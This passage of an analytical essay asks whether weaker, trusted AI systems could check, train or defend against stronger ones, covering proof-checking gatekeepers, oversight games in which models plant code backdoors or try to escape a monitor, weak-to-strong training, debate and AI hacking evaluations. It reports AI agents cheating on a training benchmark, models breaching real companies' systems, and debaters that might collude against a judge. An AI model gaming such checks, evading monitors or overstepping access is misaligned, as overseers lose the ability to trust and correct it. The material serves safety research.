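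Even if a limited AI stopped every rival project, it might not provide much time. Thomas Cederborg's 2024 post *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, originally called *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*, assumes that such an AI has permanently removed the threat from rivals. In one of his scenarios, a large population controls this AI, and a two-thirds vote is enough to launch a far more powerful system that would reorganise the world. The majority has the votes today, but a minority with different values grows every year. The majority may launch the system before it loses its two-thirds share, even though nobody has studied the system's goals carefully enough.

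One commenter objected that, by definition, an act is pivotal only if it buys ample time. Another pointed out that Arbital counts it as pivotal to give fifty researchers a huge speed advantage, even though they might still fail to solve alignment. Cederborg's scenario is speculative, but it applies to both strong and weak systems. The people who control a stabilizing system need a way to keep their own disagreements from starting another race.

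### A system that only repairs software

Suppose a government builds an AI that finds and repairs flaws in software and does nothing else. It reads the code that runs power grids, hospitals and data centres, tests repairs on copies of that code, and sends the repairs to the operators. People already do this work, but they can't keep up with the amount of code. The AI's developers can let it fail millions of times on copies of real programs without harming anyone, which avoids one of Yudkowsky's objections, that nobody can safely practise a pivotal act.

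The system would block some routes to catastrophe. *AGI Ruin* describes the danger of an AI that gets onto the internet without permission and builds something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack. Repairing computers would leave such an AI with fewer machines to hack, and would also leave criminals and ordinary spies with fewer ways in.

How long this protection lasts depends on the equipment. Suppose an electricity operator's software has 1,000 exploitable flaws and the system repairs 950. A stronger AI may need only one of the remaining 50, and the next software update will probably add more. Simple devices could stay secure for much longer. In the discussion of Critch's post, Yudkowsky asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AI would make systems unhackable even through hardware faults such as Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly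 running the same instructions. A commenter answered that engineers can already build effectively unhackable machines. These machines can't run outside code or change their own, accept very few inputs, and have several computers that compare results. Most people want faster and more flexible machines. The commenter added that real attackers still succeed by leaving infected USB drives for people to plug in.

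Better software also does not stop anyone from training a dangerous AI on their own chips, since a company that owns a data centre does not need to break into it. In Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which post back proteins, and then pays or persuades an unsuspecting person to mix them. Once the AI is online, none of these steps requires a software flaw.

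The repair system is not entirely passively safe either. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones, because the same skill works for both. An AI that can find flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker, so a stolen copy would be a useful weapon. The government would have to guard the system closely and install repairs before others learned of the flaws. Whether defenders or attackers gain more from such tools is an empirical question, but even if defenders gain far more, the training of new models would remain unrestricted.

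### Which proposals survive

Yudkowsky's argument shows that a lone laboratory cannot permanently end the acute risk period with an AI that is safe only because it is weak. A coalition also could not use a weak system once and then relax, because other people would keep trying to build stronger ones.

Yudkowsky's argument does not rule out MIRI's minimal AGI or the designs of davidad and Bengio, and it is partly a case for building something like MIRI's system. All of these are capable systems whose safety is supposed to come from design or proof. But their designers have to make a dangerous machine safe, so they can't avoid the hardest part of alignment by settling for less capability. Tegmark and Omohundro's proof checker is nearly as simple as Arbital's sealed theorem prover, but it could matter because secure chips would refuse to run software that failed the check. Its usefulness depends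 on how many of the world's chips work this way.

Weak systems can also help with inspection, verification or repair where governments already have the authority to act. They would have to keep working for years, and they would reduce the danger without ending it. This approach works only if AI improves slowly enough for the extra time to be worth having, and if most of the states that could build dangerous AI cooperate, since a weak system cannot force them to.

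## Can a weaker AI check the work of a stronger one?

A coalition might not need a strong system of its own if it could safely use someone else's. An untrusted frontier model would do the difficult work, and the coalition's weaker but trustworthy system would check the results before anyone acted on them. Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking design already divides the labour this way. How well this works depends mostly on whether the strong AI can supply evidence that a much weaker system can test.

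### When checking is easier than doing

It takes some effort to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can check the answer 89 × 97 with one multiplication. Many useful problems are also easier to check than to solve. A program that sorts records or a key that opens a lock may be hard to make, but a quick trial shows whether it works.

Other claims have no such shortcut. Suppose an AI plans a delivery route through fifty towns and claims that no shorter route exists. You can add up the distances in a minute, but confirming the claim may take nearly as much work as the AI did. It is similarly hard to confirm that a program has no security flaws, because even after a thousand attacks have failed, another might work and disprove the claim.

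Language models also tend to be better at checking than at solving. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. The stronger models in their experiments solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone, but scored 76% to 91% when they only had to decide whether a proposed answer was right. Part of this difference is expected, because a model that guesses "right" or "wrong" will often be correct, while a guessed program almost never works. The wrong answers also weren't designed to deceive the checker.

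### The gatekeeper

A *gatekeeper* is a trusted checker that allows an AI system's actions only when there is evidence that they meet a stated safety specification. Davidad (Dalrymple, 2024) developed the idea in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of the British research programme. He wanted the strong AI to produce the evidence itself, as a proof certificate. As a simplified example, suppose a coalition wants a strong AI to control the batteries that steady a regional power grid. The grid should run at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and equipment may fail if the frequency strays too far.

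Engineers, with help from AI assistants, first write a mathematical *model of the environment* that describes how the grid behaves. In this example, the controller can correct the frequency once a second, and after each correction, changes in demand can push the frequency up or down by at most 0.1 hertz.

They then write the *safety specification*, which here requires that if the frequency starts within 0.2 hertz of 50, it never strays more than 0.5 hertz from 50. Real specifications would usually limit a probability. Dalrymple's example caps the chance that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

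The strong AI designs a controller that removes half of any deviation from 50 hertz every second. It also searches for a certificate, and offers a band of 0.2 hertz on either side of 50 that the frequency can never leave. If the deviation is at most 0.2, the correction leaves at most 0.1 and demand adds at most another 0.1, so the deviation is still at most 0.2 a second later. The same reasoning applies to every later second, so the deviation can't reach the 0.5 limit.

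Finally, the small trusted checker checks this arithmetic. If the AI had offered a band of 0.15 hertz, the checker would have rejected it, because half of 0.15, plus 0.1, is 0.175, which is more than 0.15. Dalrymple wanted the checker to be simple enough that people could prove it correct too.

A real grid has thousands of interacting parts, and its controller may be a neural network too complex to summarise in one line. In her May 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann doubts that anyone can find an ordinary written proof for such a system. She favours training a second neural network to serve as the certificate. This network would compute a quantity that behaves like the height of a ball rolling down into a bowl. If the quantity falls at every step, the system must be settling towards a safe state. Finding such a quantity is hard, but checking that it falls is much easier.

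If the AI finds no certificate, the gatekeeper blocks the proposed controller. Dalrymple wanted a backup controller ready, one that performs less well but is safe in a wider range of conditions. So an untrusted AI can't get a controller approved through argument alone, but it can make the coalition fall back on the backup by failing to find proofs, whether deliberately or not. The backup might be good enough for routine grid management but too weak during an attack.

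Dalrymple later also accepted some weaker kinds of evidence, such as the record of a randomised calculation that becomes accurate if it runs for long enough. A checker can confirm that the AI followed the method, but can't always establish that the calculation ran long enough for the answer to be accurate.

### What people still have to trust

Suppose demand can push the frequency by 0.3 hertz, instead of the 0.1 the engineers assumed. Starting from a deviation of 0.2, the controller halves it to 0.1 and demand raises it to 0.4. A second later it can reach 0.5, and a second after that 0.55, which exceeds the limit. The proof's reasoning is still valid, but its assumption about demand is false for the real grid.

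Dalrymple's answer was to keep comparing measurements with the model while the system runs. In this case, a monitor could detect the first jump of 0.3 hertz and have two seconds to switch to the backup controller. That would not help with a failure that does its damage immediately or that the sensors don't measure.

The specification may also be wrong. In the example, it mentions only frequency, so the certificate would still pass if the controller steadied the frequency by cutting off a hospital whenever demand rose. A more capable AI searches through more possible controllers, so it is more likely to find one that meets the written requirement in a way nobody wanted.

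Ammann writes that, as proof-finding grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to examine those. This greatly reduces the work if a team can review a readable model instead of millions of lines of machine reasoning. But under both versions of the programme, capable AI would help write the model, and an untrusted assistant could slip in a false assumption that a later proof relies on. The proof checker would not detect the error, so people, or a weaker AI they trust, would have to find it by judgement. Ammann lists as an open question how much help the programme can get from AI agents without knowing how aligned and reliable they are.

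Someone also has to check that the certified controller is the one running. A proof about a program may no longer hold once an engineer or an intruder changes the program.

The method works best where scientists already understand the system. For early trials, Dalrymple looked for problems in which experts agree on the basic science, can measure what matters and can make reasonably stable predictions. Power grids and telephone networks meet these conditions. But there is no agreed model of how voters would respond to a persuasive chatbot, so a proof about its effect on an election would have no reliable premises.

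Proof has worked on real but small systems. Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the American military research agency, that tested proven components on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The components, which included the core of an operating system called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers. She also says that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with system size. Her programme is a bet that AI can change this. Both accounts of the gatekeeper come from its own directors, who have reason to be hopeful.

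Some claims that are too large to prove can still be checked by sampling. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person decides whether to accept a model's answer based only on a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it passes a false claim. If that limit is one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten checks. The person doesn't need to be as clever as the model, but does need checks with a known limit, and nobody has those for most practical questions.

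### Oversight as a contest

Where there is no proof or reliable check, a weaker system has to use its judgement. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for a weaker judge, human or AI, to supervise a stronger AI. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how quickly such supervision fails as the capability gap grows. They set language models against each other in four games in which a "Guard" tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it.

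They scored the players with Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. If the Guard's rating is lower than Houdini's by some gap, its chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)).

With no gap, the Guard wins half the games. With a gap of 100 points, 10^(100/400) is about 1.78, so the Guard wins 1/2.78 of the games, or about 36%. With a gap of 400 points, it wins 1/11 of them, or about 9%.

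The gap in this formula is the difference in skill at the particular game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability separately, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then estimated how much general ability helps in each role. Suppose Guard and Houdini are equally good at a game when their general ability is equal, and every four points of general ability add only one point to Houdini's skill. A Houdini with a general lead of 400 points then leads by 100 in the game, and the Guard wins 36% of the time instead of 9%. A stabilizing system could therefore have much lower general ability and still be a fair match at its own task, if extra intelligence doesn't help much with that task.

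In *Mafia*, a party game, five villagers try to identify one secret killer before they are outnumbered. In *Debate*, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third has to pick the right one. In *Backdoor Code*, Houdini tries to alter a program so that it passes its normal tests but gives a wrong output for one secret input, and the Guard inspects the code. In *Wargames*, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape from a monitoring AI, and a third model decides what happens after each move.

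| Game | Who benefits from greater general ability | Estimated oversight success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges, hardly the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors, hardly the escaping AI | 9.4% |

At this capability gap, the judge in Debate learns almost nothing from the argument. Debate still scores much higher than the other three games because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

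These are also estimates from fitted lines rather than results of actual games. The tested models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points, so the largest real gap was 274. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers did not succeed much more than half the time against the weakest Guards. More capable attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. This advantage should run out once nearly every backdoor works, unless still stronger models also learn to hide them better, but the estimates depend on it continuing.

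The estimates already include some help for the Guard from *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a model stronger still. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the best result for each game. Every step has to succeed, so four steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only about 41% of the time. In theory, using several steps helps a lot in games that favour the Guard when both players are equally capable, but a single step is best in games that favour Houdini. In either case, the coalition would have to trust each new supervisor because a weaker one had approved it.

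Overall oversight success generally fell as the capability gap grew. The exact percentages are less useful, because the models were only role-playing deception on instruction, and their backdoors were simpler than real ones, which may be spread over many files. Real attackers might do better, but a real inspector might also have tools and time that these Guards lacked.

### Can a weak teacher train a strong student?

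A coalition could also use its weaker system to train a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. The weak model made many mistakes, and the researchers wanted to know whether GPT-4 would merely copy them.

Researchers measured how well a stronger model (the student) learned from a weaker one (the teacher) by the *performance gap recovered*. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines this as the student's gain over the teacher's score, divided by the gain the student would make if trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap (15 of 30 percentage points).

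On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers where they differed from the teacher's. The method did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task commonly used in training models to behave well. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) notes that the method also struggled with chess puzzles and that the student sometimes learned to imitate the teacher's errors.

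Later work suggests that the size of the gap matters. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with 7 billion parameters improved more under a teacher of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. But a larger student could also gain more than a smaller one, so the gap was not the only factor.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports a much higher figure from an experiment in which nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better training methods. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting known methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chatbot preferences. The AI agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on programming. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but made programming results worse.

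These results are weaker evidence about a real weak supervisor than they seem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains that the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a program that held the correct answers and returned a score. The weak teacher supplied the training examples, but the correct answers determined which method won. A coalition supervising a superhuman system would not have those answers. Some agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, one ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer. The researchers noticed and disqualified these attempts.

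When the researchers tried one of the successful methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training equipment, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own judgements. So far, the high figures come from a student model with 4 billion parameters.

In all these experiments, the student had no reason to resist its teacher. The results are therefore much better evidence about whether a coalition could turn a weak safe system into a stronger one than about whether it could supervise a model that already has its own goals.

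### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for strong AI systems to expose each other's errors. For example, one debater might claim that White can force a win from some chess position within forty moves. The judge cannot examine every possible game, but an opponent can choose the reply most likely to refute the claim, the first debater can answer it, and so on until the game ends. If both play perfectly, the result of that one game settles the claim, and the judge only has to recognise checkmate.

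*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the general result that, with perfect debaters, a judge with a practical amount of computing power can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class includes problems that could take astronomically long to solve directly. But real debaters aren't perfect, and many arguments never reach a point as easy to judge as checkmate in chess.

Early experiments had mixed results. Debate helped when the judge could not see decisive evidence, such as the passage a question was about, because the debaters quoted from it. It helped less when the judge could see everything. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one strong model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. When the strong model could choose which answer to defend, debate was less likely than consultancy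 to make the judge accept a wrong one. But when the model had chosen correctly, the judge did slightly worse with debate than with consultancy.

The 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues help explain the mixed results. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They tested five pairs of strong and weak models on 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, and gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers when scoring the judges. For three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. For the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

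Debate sometimes helped even when the judge was much worse at solving problems than the strong model. In one pair that benefited, the strong model solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles and the judge only 12.5%. In one that did not, the models were much closer, solving 65% and 52% of the programming problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. One of the unsuccessful judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. It tended to summarise the disagreement instead of working out who was right.

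A single objection from the critic gave nearly all the benefit of a longer argument, so the method would need fairly little compute. A coalition could also test a judge in advance by measuring whether the critic has more knowledge than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

The critic in these experiments was as strong as the model it criticised, and neither planned to deceive the judge. A coalition that took both models from the same untrusted developer could not assume that neither planned to. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate against the judge instead of exposing each other.

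### Which checks a stabilizing system could rely on

A weak checker is good enough when the strong AI can attach a certificate, or when a simple test settles the question. A coalition could accept a software repair from an untrusted AI if it came with a proof that the new code has a stated security property. The checker would not have to improve as the AI became stronger. As in the power grid example, this requires people to have a correct model and specification, and the AI to be able to find the proof. A weak system could also check compliance with a treaty's size limit, if the numbers are genuine.

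Checking becomes less reliable as the capability gap grows when the weaker system has to notice deception or choose between arguments. How much this matters depends on how many times the stronger system has to escape detection. If a Guard finds one hidden backdoor in ten, an attacker who needs a single backdoor succeeds 90% of the time. An attacker who needs twenty to go unnoticed succeeds about 12% of the time, assuming the chances are independent and one discovery ends the attempt. A poor checker could therefore still deter a long series of small violations, but it would be nearly useless against one decisive act.

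Reading a stronger model's reasoning could help a weaker AI check its work, but according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, that model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

There is almost no evidence on whether a weaker AI can check open-ended work. These experiments did not test a weak judge on a ten-year research plan, a military strategy or a stronger model's claim that it is safe to release. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could break such questions into smaller objections that a judge can check, but they tested only problems with definite answers. Researchers can measure a judge's errors only when they have an answer key, and a coalition would most want a judge for questions that lack one. Until somebody solves this problem, the cautious choice is to use the stronger AI only for work that comes with a certificate or a decisive test.

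## Can a weaker AI defend infrastructure against stronger attackers?

A gatekeeper can reject an untrusted AI's work if it comes without proof, but an attacker doesn't submit anything for approval. Suppose a hostile state uses a frontier model to break into a power company. The stabilizing system has to protect the company's existing equipment, much of it old, against an opponent that may be better at finding flaws. Its chances depend partly on the *offence-defence balance*, which is whether a given investment helps the attacker or the defender more. If attackers must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the defender can succeed with much less money or skill than they have.

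### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

The balance between attack and defense can shift even when neither side invents anything new. A wall along half a country's border achieves little because invaders can go around it, but a wall twice as long would close the border. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied simple mathematical models of invasions and cyberattacks. In both, extra investment by the two sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

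Their cyberattack model concerns *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker has the resources to find A of them and the defender has the resources to find D, and the defender repairs everything it finds. If both search at random, the attacker can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

A × (N − D)/N

Neither A nor D can be larger than N. The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws.

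| Flaws the defender finds and repairs | Usable flaws for an equally capable attacker | Usable flaws for an attacker that finds twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the defender repairs only half of 100 flaws, an attacker twice as capable as the defender can use twice as many of the rest as an equally capable attacker could. If the defender repairs 90, the stronger attacker can use only one more, because so few are left. A weaker AI can therefore defend well if it is thorough enough, and a government can make it somewhat more thorough by running many copies at once.

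But the model assumes that enough effort will reveal any flaw. If ten flaws are too subtle for the weaker AI to recognise, more computing power won't help, and a stronger attacker can still use them. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender because flaws that both sides find get repaired. They thought the short-term effect of automation was ambiguous, but expected defence to win in the long run if its tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

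Somebody also has to pay for the tools and install the repairs, because an attacker who spends a little has an advantage over a defender who spends nothing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the later shift towards defence happens only if companies invest in it.

### The advantages on each side

Unless the software is open source, the defender can usually read the source code, while an attacker may have to infer how the program works from its behavior. The defender can also search a program for flaws before releasing it. A government can probably afford more compute than a criminal group, though perhaps not more than a rival state. It can also use its legal authority to disconnect unsafe machines, arrest attackers within its borders, and order companies to install fixes.

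The attacker chooses the target and the moment, and often needs to succeed only once. Suppose a country has 200 exposed control systems, each with a 2% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can exploit. The chance that none has such a flaw is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, so the attacker has a 98% chance of being able to breach at least one. If the stabilizing system reduces the chance of a flaw to 0.1% per system, the attacker's chance drops to 18%. Lowering it to 1% would require reducing the chance of a flaw to about 0.005% per system.

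These figures assume that a flaw in one system doesn't change the chance of a flaw in another. In practice, many operators buy the same equipment. If all 200 systems ran identical software, the attacker would have a 2% chance of being able to break into all of them and a 98% chance of being able to break into none. The average is four systems in either case, but losing 200 at once is far more dangerous than losing four in different places. It may therefore be worth using several kinds of equipment, even if some are slightly less secure.

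A single successful attack also may not cause a catastrophe. A break-in at one substation might leave a town without power. If the attacker needs to compromise 20 of the 200 systems to black out the country, and each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, the chance of a national blackout is less than one in a million. A defender can gain a lot by keeping systems separate, even if it can't make each one secure.

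### Software that withstood attack

HACMS, the DARPA project that Ammann cites, showed that a defence can work without a clever defender operating it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA first gave professional attackers six weeks with a small drone, its source code and its design documents. The attackers crashed the legitimate operator's computer and took control of the drone in flight.

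Researchers then rewrote much of the drone's software using *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that software has certain properties. They proved that the drone would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and ruled out the memory errors that many attacks exploit. The attackers got another six weeks with full access to the new source code but couldn't break in.

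The second test was harder, and more realistic because operators can rarely replace all their software. The researchers added an ordinary, unverified Linux system to process camera images, and used the verified seL4 core to keep it apart from the flight controls. They then gave the attackers full control of the Linux system. During one flight, the attackers destroyed the camera software, but the drone kept flying normally. The attackers also failed to disrupt Boeing's helicopter, which used a similar arrangement.

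This is promising for a weaker defender because a proof covers every possible input, including those that only a much smarter attacker would think of. The protection doesn't weaken as attackers improve, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access. Jamming could still block messages to the drone. Fisher and colleagues also describe a tool that found errors in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. The errors were in a part the proof didn't cover and in the description of the hardware.

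Verification also makes software take longer to develop and can make it run slower. Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about two person-years, and proving it correct took another eleven. Passing a message between programs took 227 processor cycles, about 10% more than the 206 on a similar unverified system. In 2017, the strongest methods could handle programs of roughly 100,000 lines. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommended verifying only the most important parts, such as those that keep other programs apart.

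People carried out the attacks in these tests about a decade ago. A frontier model might do no better than they did against the proven code, but it might be better at finding where the proof's assumptions fail, such as a fault in the hardware.

### Finding and repairing flaws automatically

Most infrastructure runs on unverified software, so defenders have to find and repair its flaws. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested how much of this work AI could do. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, the systems had to find and repair flaws in real software without human help.

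In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152, and the teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit repairs. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems found only 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

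These results are impressive for such cheap tools, but 20 of the 63 planted flaws remained unrepaired, which would have left many ways in for an attacker that could find every flaw. The total of 54 also combines the discoveries of all seven systems.

By March 2026, the finalists had gone on to find 83 flaws in more than 30 widely used software projects, including Android and Linux. But the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori, the company that came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their own staff were good enough, and others couldn't get permission. Many also run customised equipment, which makes repairs hard to test. A government with legal authority might solve these problems, but a more capable AI alone would not.

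### How capable AI attackers have become

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how well they can hack simulated networks. In one simulation, "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps to go from first surveying a company's network to fully controlling it. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all the steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May, a newer version of Mythos had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

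These networks were small and poorly protected. The models began with access to them, no defenders responded, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos could break into a well-defended network.

A harder simulation called "Zero Energy" gave a partial answer to this question in December 2026. Its network had stronger protections, including encrypted internal traffic and a separate computer for administrators, and its designers had not planted a way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it could finish, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

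The test still favoured the attackers in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and one of the network's Windows protections. Automated security software was running, but nobody was there to respond to an intrusion. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI considers its findings a conservative estimate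 of what the models can do.

The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models shows that a modest capability gap can separate a model that always fails from one that always succeeds. Relying on a weaker defender is therefore risky. If a defender had used GPT-5.6 Sol to test this network, it might have concluded that the network was safe.

### Defenders are choosing the strongest models

Defenders in 2026 have mostly looked for the most capable AI they could get. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. These organisations could then repair their software before attackers had a model of similar ability.

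OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In August, it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. OpenAI had a stronger model, Astra, but had just delayed its release over its hacking abilities. Defenders were still getting a frontier model with fewer restrictions, rather than a weaker model designed to be especially safe.

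Governments are doing much the same. Two British pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI used frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform and found an error that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the NCSC also plans to build a national "Cyber Shield" with frontier AI. It would start by finding weaknesses and later repair them automatically.

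These choices are evidence that a safe but weaker system is not the best defender available. A developer can instead restrict access to a dangerous model, keeping it from attackers while defenders use it to prepare. But the defenders' advantage is temporary. Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

Defenders may not need the strongest model for every task. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI distinguishes finding flaws from writing *exploits*, the programs that use a flaw to break in. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but the evidence about finding flaws was mixed. Across 21 major organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also greatly increased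 spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked it with several other AI tools when Mythos found one minor flaw in it and reported four that weren't real. AISLE, a start-up, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos, although recognising a published flaw may be easier than finding a new one.

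A weaker defender might therefore find most of the flaws that a stronger attacker could use, especially if it can search for longer. But the ability to write exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos raises fewer false alarms. A weaker system might find the same flaws but report them among hundreds of false alarms, which engineers would have to check by hand.

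### Where trust matters more than strength

Finding flaws in a copy of a program is fairly safe. Letting an AI change a live power grid is riskier, and a stronger model isn't necessarily a better choice for that job. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models breached other organisations' systems. An operator who gave such a model control of its equipment might create the danger it wanted to prevent.

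Attackers can let an AI experiment freely because they don't care what it breaks, while defenders have to keep hospitals and power stations running. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC worries automated defence will fall behind for this reason. He recommends starting with the least risky actions, which often means advising a person instead of changing a system directly. He also wants research into how to prove that an action is low-risk.

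A weaker but verified system could have an advantage in speed. Suppose a frontier model detects an intruder immediately but has to wait two hours for an engineer to approve its response. A simpler system would be worse at recognising unusual attacks, but if it had a proof that it can disconnect office computers without interrupting the electricity supply, it could stop the attacks it did recognise within seconds.

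### Can hardened systems do without a strong defender?

The best reply to the evidence about stronger attackers is that defenders can prepare before an attack, so they don't have to outthink the attackers during it. A coalition could have the most capable AI available write secure software, with proofs for a gatekeeper to check. Once operators had installed the software, it would keep working even if attackers later had a much more capable AI.

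HACMS supports this reply, and the Zero Energy result does not refute it, because the simulated network had many standard protections but its designers had not proved its software free of whole classes of flaws. The result shows that ordinary hardening may not be enough against the latest models. The reply is therefore much stronger for verified systems, of which there are still very few, than for those that merely follow good security advice.

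Attackers could still get in even if the software were perfect. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of these were phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, and the misuse of valid accounts. A proof that a program accepts only the right password doesn't help if an employee gives the password away. Operators can reduce these risks by using passkeys, which replace passwords and are harder to steal, and by limiting what each account can do.

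Old equipment is a bigger obstacle. Many energy companies still use systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet. Haigh advises replacing internet-facing systems that operators can't scan, patch or monitor, or taking them offline. This requires money and time more than intelligence. A weaker AI could help plan and check the work, but attackers can strike before an operator has replaced twenty years' worth of equipment.

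A weaker AI is more promising for building and maintaining secure systems than for fighting a stronger AI that is already inside the network. It could protect a grid control centre with a small, verified core much sooner than it could protect a typical company with thousands of employees and a mix of old and new software.

### Biology and persuasion

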